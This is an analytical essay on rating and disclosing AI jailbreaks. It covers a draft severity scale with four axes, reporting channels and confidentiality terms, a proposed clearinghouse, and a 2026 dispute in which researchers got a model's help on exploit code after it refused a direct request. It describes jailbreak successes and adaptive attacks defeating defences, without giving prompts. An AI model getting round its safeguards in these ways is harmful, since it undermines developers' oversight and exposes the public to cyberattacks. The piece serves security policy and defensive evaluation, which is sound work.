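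None of these calculations covers attacks outside the set. A capable attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to defeat it, rather than choosing at random from the testers' list. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, designed attacks against 12 recent defences and got past them with success rates above 90%, although the original tests had reported rates near zero. Those tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used. Testers who report "none found" should therefore describe the set of attacks, how they chose from it, how often they tried each one, and whether they adapted their methods to the safeguards.

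## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A tester who has confirmed a jailbreak still has to tell the developer how urgent it is. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic later wrote that there was no agreed standard for which findings developers should fix first or when governments should act. In early July it published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work.

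The five CJS levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real problem.

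| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many targets or attack types |
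| Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

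Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a technique might need a very skilled prompt writer and dozens of retries, yet produce an exploit that would have taken a professional weeks to write.

Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 100 flaws in a program and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the five.

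Anthropic scores ease of weaponization assuming the attacker already knows the technique. The expert hours that AISI reports measure the time spent finding a jailbreak, so they would count towards discoverability.

The discoverability score can also depend on what the finder does. A jailbreak that any hobbyist could find by chance could be scored at either end of the axis if the first person to find it reports it in confidence. The full score seems right in that case, because other hobbyists could still find the jailbreak. Otherwise a developer could lower the rating by getting the finder to sign a confidentiality agreement.

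### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level. However, if the capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

Reviewers can raise the initial level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software
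- the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon
- the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings

Anthropic also published sample ratings. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. An example of SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a website's database) from common tutorials rates CJS-0. Almost any sensible scale would rate these two examples the same way, so they give little guidance on the cases in between.

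The zero-gain rule is useful for developers that set a wide safety margin. A jailbreak that gets past one of their precautionary blocks rates CJS-0 if a free tool would have given the same answer.

The rule doesn't fit well with the advice on combined findings. A jailbreak might add nothing by itself but supply the missing step for another one. An assessor who stops at zero would never consider the combination, so checking for combinations first would be safer.

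Developers have an incentive to understate severity, so a rule against lowering the level makes sense. But the rule applies only after the assessor has scored the axes, so an assessor who wants a lower rating can still score the axes lower. A zero for capability gain is enough to reduce any jailbreak to CJS-0.

### Log4Shell before and after it was public

Log4Shell was a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Researchers at Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, according to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?* Anthropic gives three related examples in which a jailbroken model identifies the flaw.

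Two of the examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker a new capability and rates as more severe. The third example is set in the present, when the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but in the third the jailbreak adds no capability, so it rates CJS-0.

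This correctly describes what the jailbreak added, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous Log4Shell is, since an unpatched server is as easy to break into as it was in 2021.

The December examples also show why reviewers need to be able to raise a severity level. A jailbreak that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it covers a single vulnerability. If it was also hard to use and secret, its total score might be modest, even though its output could have compromised a huge number of systems. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level closely matches this case.

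But the present-day example could mislead a tester. Benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitBench use known flaws because the answers are easy to check. By the logic of the third example, finding one of these flaws adds nothing, since an attacker could look it up. But a jailbroken model that finds an old flaw by analysing the code rather than remembering it could probably find new flaws of similar difficulty. The assessor should score the ability that the test demonstrated. Otherwise, a jailbreak could be rated CJS-0 only because the testers chose a known flaw.

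### Can an easy jailbreak outrank a powerful one?

A weak jailbreak might be a public prompt that works on every kind of task at the first try but takes attackers only slightly beyond free tools. It would score 1 for capability gain and the maximum on every other axis. A powerful jailbreak might produce exploits that only top experts could write, which would score 4 for capability gain. But if it took specialists months to find, needed great skill to use and worked on only one vulnerability, it would score the minimum on every other axis.

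The weak jailbreak has a higher total score than the powerful one, although it scores three points lower on capability gain. Mitchell describes three steps for discoverability: already public, findable with standard red-team effort, and needing specialist work and confidential reporting. If scores are whole numbers, the top and bottom steps are at least two points apart, so the weak jailbreak leads by at least two points on discoverability. It must also lead by at least one point each on breadth and ease, which makes at least four points across the three axes. Its initial level is therefore at least as high as the powerful jailbreak's, wherever the cut-offs lie.

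Whether this ordering is wrong depends on the threat. OpenAI worries about moderately skilled people attacking many weakly protected systems. A public prompt that helps thousands of these people a little could do more damage than a secret technique known to five specialists. For an attack on a power grid or a central bank, the powerful jailbreak matters far more. Reviewers can raise its level, but then the rating depends more on their judgement than on the scores. Publishing the four scores next to the level would let readers with different concerns judge the severity for themselves.

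### Adding scores on an exponential scale

Adding scores can produce severity levels that rise exponentially. The harm from a jailbreak is roughly the product of four quantities: how much it adds to an attack, how many kinds of attack it works on, how many people can obtain it, and what share of them can use it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding points would be correct if every point on every axis multiplied the risk by the same factor. For example, if each point doubled the risk, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be eight times as serious.

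A one-point increase probably doesn't mean the same increase in severity on every axis. Publishing a secret technique could raise the number of people who have it from five to 50,000, while cutting the attempts needed from three to one might save each of them a few minutes. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit" and gives no data on past misuse that would show how much severity a point represents, so for now the levels are better treated as a ranking than as a measurement.

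The zero-gain rule also makes mathematical sense. If a jailbreak adds no capability, the product is zero whatever the other quantities are, but a sum could still be high. The drawback is that changing the weak jailbreak's capability gain from 1 to 0 would take it from a high total to CJS-0. A small disagreement on that axis can therefore matter more than a large one on any other.

Averaging the levels would also be a mistake, because it can make the more harmful set of findings look less severe. If each level is four times as serious as the one below, and a CJS-1 finding counts as one unit of harm, a model with one CJS-4 finding and nine CJS-1 findings has a total of 73 units, while a model with ten CJS-2 findings has only 40. Yet the first model has the lower average level, 1.3 compared with 2.

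### Who chooses the baseline

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the choice of existing tools for comparison can decide the whole rating. Anthropic's list includes scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software random inputs), public exploit frameworks and similar public resources, and its June outline added weaker AI models. The draft doesn't assign the choice to an independent party. In the June dispute, Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself, though it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

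Two assessors could reach different severity levels from the same test results, because each has to decide how reliable an alternative must be to count. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in 45 of 50 runs, and a weaker public model finds it in 2 of 50. Under the June wording, the score should be low because the weaker model can reach the same capability. But if each run costs $20, finding the flaw costs about $22 on average with the jailbroken model and $500 with the weaker one. An attacker searching 1,000 programs with similar flaws would pay about $22,000 with the jailbroken model and $500,000 with the weaker one. Mitchell's account of the framework also counts a large reduction in the expertise, time or resources an attack needs, so under that account the jailbreak's gain would be more than zero.

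Raters also have to decide whether the baseline should include other models that an attacker would have to jailbreak first. If it does, and two companies' models are equally capable and equally easy to jailbreak, each can serve as the baseline for the other, and both jailbreaks rate CJS-0. Each rating is correct in a narrow sense, because fixing one model would leave attackers with the other. But the ratings give neither company a reason to fix its model first, even though fixing both would take a real capability away from attackers.

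The baseline also rises over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. As public models improve, the same jailbreak will tend to receive a lower rating, even if the total harm from AI-assisted attacks is growing. A fall in CJS levels between two releases is therefore not evidence that the later safeguards are better.

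### Comparison with CVSS

The nearest equivalent for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as the kind of standard that jailbreaks lack. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and IBM reports that the Log4Shell flaw immediately received a 10. A CJS level falls when detection improves, but a CVSS base score doesn't, because it describes the flaw itself.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), written for security practitioners, treats the history of CVSS as a warning. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The article cites research that found that choosing fixes by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its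 CVSS-based repair requirements with a decision framework that takes more context into account.

CJS covers part of this gap, because ease and discoverability help indicate how likely people are to use a jailbreak. But none of the four axes records whether attackers are already using it. That is odd, because Anthropic's June example of the most severe kind of jailbreak was one that someone was actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for such a jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A reviewer could raise the level for active use, but reporting it separately would be simpler.

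Resilient Cyber also argues that ratings should reflect what the jailbroken model can access, since a customer service chatbot is less dangerous than an agent that controls a company's servers. This access matters a lot to a business worried about its own AI system, but less when a criminal misuses a general-purpose model, because the criminal chooses which tools to connect.

The article also objects to AI companies maintaining a scale for their own models, because it will have the same credibility problem as a scale that software vendors maintain for their own bugs. It suggests that a more natural owner would be OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author and a representative of Anthropic are both founding members of that project.

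### Developers as judges of their own products

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) extends the objection from who owns the scale to who does the grading. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They argue that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak is against their interests. Developers also often grade reports against unpublished rubrics, and a finding that one company treats as top severity might be one that another considers minor.

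The published terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* support the complaint about rubrics. The programme pays for jailbreaks of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to set the amount. Anthropic decides what counts as substantially harmful at its "sole criteria and discretion".

A dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a jailbreak's severity. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, explosives and other subjects, and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. That standard is reasonable, and screenshots rarely meet it, but Anthropic both set the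 standard and applied it to its own product.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence of bias comes mainly from their own experience. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, and Gleave reports that the developers listen but contest severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. These disputes don't show how often the developers were wrong, since outside testers also have reasons to rate their own discoveries highly. To test for bias, a developer and an independent panel could score the same 30 jailbreaks without seeing each other's ratings. If the developer's scores were consistently lower, especially for capability gain, that would be strong evidence of bias.

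CJS partly addresses the criticism because its rubric is public, so outsiders can dispute it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the override would appear in published statistics.

### Reporting channels and confidentiality

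A severity scale is of little use if reports don't reach someone who can apply it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on chemical weapons and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record could later help someone prove negligence. Understaffing would explain the lack of a personal reply equally well.

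OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers may not discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher who found it may warn the other companies.

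A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, so some secrecy is necessary, but permanent secrecy is harder to justify. In traditional software security, researchers typically kept a flaw quiet for a few months while the vendor repaired it, and could still tell other affected parties privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. The agreements would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

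Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 meets several of these demands. Anyone can submit a report through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the channel, but think Anthropic opened it because of political pressure over Fable 5, since its programme for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed.

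The cyber channel is unpaid. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels could lead a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak on the black market. An unpaid channel will attract people who want credit or a fix, but probably fewer who would need to spend weeks searching for a jailbreak.

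In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks involving biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they claim that a researcher outside the bounties cannot report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. However, the form's stated scope did not cover narrow jailbreaks or those involving chemical weapons.

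Google, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that users should report bad answers inside the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a quick fix is sometimes possible when it trained a classifier against one reported technique within about two weeks. However, the classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

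Google's argument is a reason not to promise quick fixes, but it doesn't justify refusing detailed reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product tools, they found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form that didn't guarantee any action. Neither had a place to describe the method used to get a bad answer, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### An independent clearinghouse

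For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would check who the researchers were, accept their reports all year and grade them against a standard rubric, with outside specialists confirming that the outputs were dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a developer-financed fund, and release statistics on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

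The proposed arrangement is modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. No single vendor can indefinitely suppress a finding reported there. Notifying all developers at once would also help with the baseline problem, because two companies whose models share a weakness could fix it together instead of each citing the other's model as a reason not to hurry.

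But disclosure is harder to coordinate for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A software patch usually removes a specific error, and anyone with the patched program can test it. A classifier update may stop one version of a jailbreak but not a rewording, so the clearinghouse would often struggle to tell when it was safe to publish. It would also need permission to try prohibited requests on each company's models, and its archive of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Developers would still help write the rubric and pay the bounties, but paying through a shared fund would give any one company less influence over its own ratings.

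Parts of such a system already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's process, though developers can choose whether to respond to them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it. Anthropic has separately promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

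The clearinghouse would also need a rubric that developers accept, and CJS is an obvious candidate for cyber jailbreaks. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described CJS as an early draft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, but that doesn't commit them to publishing ratings of jailbreaks in their own models.

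## The Fable 5 withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic began drafting its severity scale after a dispute over a single jailbreak report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but the US government considered it serious enough to restrict a product already on general sale. Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and one outside expert that Anthropic showed it to.

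| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
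| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

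The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

### What Amazon's researchers found

According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its statement on the day of the controls, Anthropic had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The exploit code matters because Anthropic's July policy puts writing exploits in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 is meant to block, whereas finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk.

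Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic asked for her opinion. She writes in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for help, but the researchers then got the help another way.

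Adding planted flaws was sensible, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that someone has just written. But a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that has survived years of review in real software. As Moussouris describes it, the test material included no previously unknown flaws in software that people were using.

Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Opus could have written the answers. Anthropic attributes them to Fable 5, which is good evidence because the company could easily have defended itself if Opus had written them. The public accounts don't include the researchers' number of attempts or success rate.

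### Anthropic's tests of weaker models

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. It reports that many of them could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. It lists eight: Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.4), and five of its own, ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

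Only Anthropic has reported these results. They are plausible, especially for an exploit simple enough for Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write. However, Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs, so the weaker models may have succeeded every time or once in 50 attempts. It also doesn't say whether they had to search as much code as Fable 5 did. Anthropic says that "every" model wrote the exploit but only that "many" found the flaws, so some models may have missed some of the flaws.

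If the results are right, they are strong evidence that jailbreaking Fable 5 gave attackers little extra capability, because they could get the same exploit from Haiku. Anthropic also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without being jailbroken.

But the results don't show that Fable 5's safeguards worked. The safeguards blocked a direct request, and the researchers got the help anyway. The comparison with Haiku measures how useful the output was. Haiku would have matched Fable 5 on an easy exploit even if Fable 5 had had no safeguards, so the comparison can't distinguish a small gap in the safeguards from a complete failure that the researchers happened to test on easy tasks.

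Anthropic favours the first explanation. According to Axios, its officials told the government that the jailbreak did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The company later described the behaviour as a borderline case, in which the technique unlocked routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution. To confirm this, testers would have to check whether the safeguards block the technique when it is used for work that Anthropic considers dangerous. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which could mean either that Amazon's researchers did not obtain such capabilities or that the technique could not unlock them.

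Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to help determine whether the jailbreak provides a real capability gain. Testers would take valuable, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some people would attack it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and others would use the two weaker models. Nobody would know in advance where the flaw was. The gain would be real if the Fable 5 group did better. Anthropic's account of its tests doesn't include an experiment like this.

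### The government's case

The government's best argument starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for general release. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within two days of the launch. Officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

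The tests of weaker models don't fully answer this argument, because the officials were also worried about what the technique might obtain next. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, so the government did not regard the others as national security threats. The same flaw in the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 could therefore deserve different responses, even if the first people to use it obtained the same easy exploit from both models.

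Officials also asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said they felt they had "proof". If the NSA had used the technique to get help that weaker models could not provide, the jailbreak would be far more serious than Anthropic says.

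The press reports don't describe what the NSA tested. "Possible to strip away" could refer to a working universal jailbreak, or to the general view, which Anthropic shares, that a determined attacker can defeat any guardrail. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, so it may not have been a neutral reviewer.

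Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites Semafor's reporting that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, it was unclear how the White House had learned of the access or which organisation was involved. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

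The government's argument for acting quickly is stronger than the evidence it has made public. On 12 June nobody knew the limits of the technique. Anthropic could restore the model after a few days offline, but the damage from a serious attack might be permanent. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

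Anthropic replied that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a frontier model. AISI's record supports this, since by the end of 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks, which are worse than narrow ones, in every system it had tested. In *They screwed us* (2026), an official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway, but Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

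The uncertainty seems to be a better reason for a short pause for testing than for 18 days of export controls. The controls also hindered testing because, as Mowshowitz points out, they shut out AISI, which had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards before launch and was well placed to check how far the technique went.

### Amazon and the outside experts

Amazon's spokesperson has said publicly only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to examine Fable 5. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy raising the jailbreak almost by accident.

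Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. This concern is consistent with Anthropic's test results. If eight weaker models can write the same exploit, one could conclude either that Fable 5 poses no special danger or that the other eight need better safeguards too. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so the restrictions no longer affected only Anthropic.

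Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to play down the finding. That makes its warning more credible, but doesn't show that its researchers thought the jailbreak justified a recall. Amazon later reviewed the evidence with Anthropic and joined the work on the severity scale, but neither step shows how severe it considered the finding.

Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail. She argues that they made defensive requests that security staff need a model to answer. The disagreement is largely about policy. If Fable 5 should have helped when asked directly, its first refusal was a false positive and the researchers only got around a mistake. But under Anthropic's rules, they obtained help that the safeguards were set to block, so it was a jailbreak even if the help was harmless.

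Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that models of Mythos's class are good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore useful testimony about what other models can do, but not about how far this jailbreak went.

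The letter's general claim is also doubtful. In Lee and Brumley's tests in May, Claude Mythos Preview completed far more browser exploits than GPT-5.5. Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". The signatories could still be right that other models match Fable 5 on the simpler work in Amazon's report. But Anthropic would have had little reason to put such strict safeguards on Fable 5 if Mythos were no better than its rivals at anything.

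Axios, Fortune and CyberScoop's coverage of the dispute quotes no independent researcher who had read the report and agreed with the government. This is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her.

### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, quotes Anthropic's warning that some of these tasks would fall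 back to Opus 4.8 in the near term. Anthropic didn't publish a false-positive rate for the classifier.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure, if accurate, is evidence that a meaningful fix was possible, at least for the reported technique, but the additional false positives support the prediction about defenders. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

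The 99% figure comes only from Anthropic, which does not explain what it counted as a case. If the cases were repeats of the researchers' own requests, the figure is weak evidence about reworded requests. A persistent attacker might also get through eventually, although Anthropic expects such successes to be of little use.

Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's account can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same help in the same conversation. The classifier therefore adds little protection if Anthropic is right that the technique reached only routine work. It adds much more if the technique could have reached something that only Fable 5 can do, as the government feared.

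CAISI's favourable opinion of the old and new safeguards is also known only through Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes it to the company. Even if Anthropic has summarised CAISI's view fairly, the praise covers both the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed and their replacements, so it can't show how much better the new ones are or whether CAISI regarded the original jailbreak as minor.

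Lifting the controls doesn't independently confirm the repair either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had withdrawn them after evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, and Fox Business noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter saying that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These promises about the company's conduct could have mattered to officials as much as any test result. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

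### Scoring the jailbreak on the four CJS axes

The public facts answer some of the scale's four questions better than others:

| Axis | What the public facts support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or close to it for the flaws in the report, if Anthropic's tests are right | Whether the technique could obtain help that weaker models can't give |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but mostly one kind of task | Whether it works for malware, chains of exploits or other prohibited work |
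| Ease of weaponization | The technique was simple, but using the output took several manual steps | How many retries it needed, and how much work a real attack would take |
| Discoverability | High, because the technique soon became public | Whether anyone else was using it before Amazon reported it |

Only discoverability can be scored fairly confidently, and its score rose during the dispute. On 11 June, only Amazon, Anthropic and some officials had the finding, which would favour a lower score. By 15 June, Moussouris and several news organisations had described the technique publicly, so it would get the full score. The government's response contributed to this change by drawing attention to the jailbreak.

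Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponization, while Moussouris describes a process with several manual steps, which suggests a lower one. But her steps produced scripts for testing repairs, and an attacker would need different scripts. A middle score is only a guess without a retry count or an attempt at a real attack.

Breadth also depends on tests that nobody has described. Finding ten flaws with one technique shows that it works on several targets, but finding each flaw is the same kind of task. The single exploit demonstration suggests slightly more breadth. If the NSA did remove all the guardrails, breadth should score near the maximum.

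Capability gain matters most here because a score of zero would make the rating CJS-0. Zero seems the most likely score on the evidence in Amazon's report, but that score rests on Anthropic's own comparison and applies only to the help that the researchers obtained. To justify a higher score, the government would have needed just one example of the technique getting Fable 5 to do something that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not, but the officials quoted in the press did not give one.

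## Comparing models from different developers

The dispute over Fable 5 depended partly on a comparison between rival companies' models, which Anthropic had run itself. In July 2026, FAR.AI published an independent comparison, the *AI Security Leaderboard*, for which it tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

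A difference between two models' results is good evidence about their safeguards only if the testers used the same requests, attacks, budget and grader for both. They must also have accessed both models through the same kind of product at about the same time.

Some of these conditions are harder to meet than they look. The same budget could mean the same number of attempts or the same amount of money. If an attempt costs 2 cents on one model and 10 cents on another, $100 buys 5,000 attempts on the first and 1,000 on the second. The product tested matters because a company may run different safeguards on its chat app, its coding tools and its API (the interface through which other software uses the model). The test date also matters because a company can change its safeguards without renaming the model. Anthropic, for example, sold Fable 5 with one set of cyber classifiers in early June and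 a stricter set in July.

Attacks are the hardest part of a comparison to keep the same. FAR.AI used a fixed list. Anyone with such a list can repeat the test on a new model, but real attackers change their methods when one fails. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says security evaluations have to keep evolving because attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. Testers could instead give equally skilled teams the same number of hours on each model and let them adapt their attacks. That is closer to a real attack, but it costs more, and the results depend on luck and on which models the teams already know best.

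### How FAR.AI ran the test

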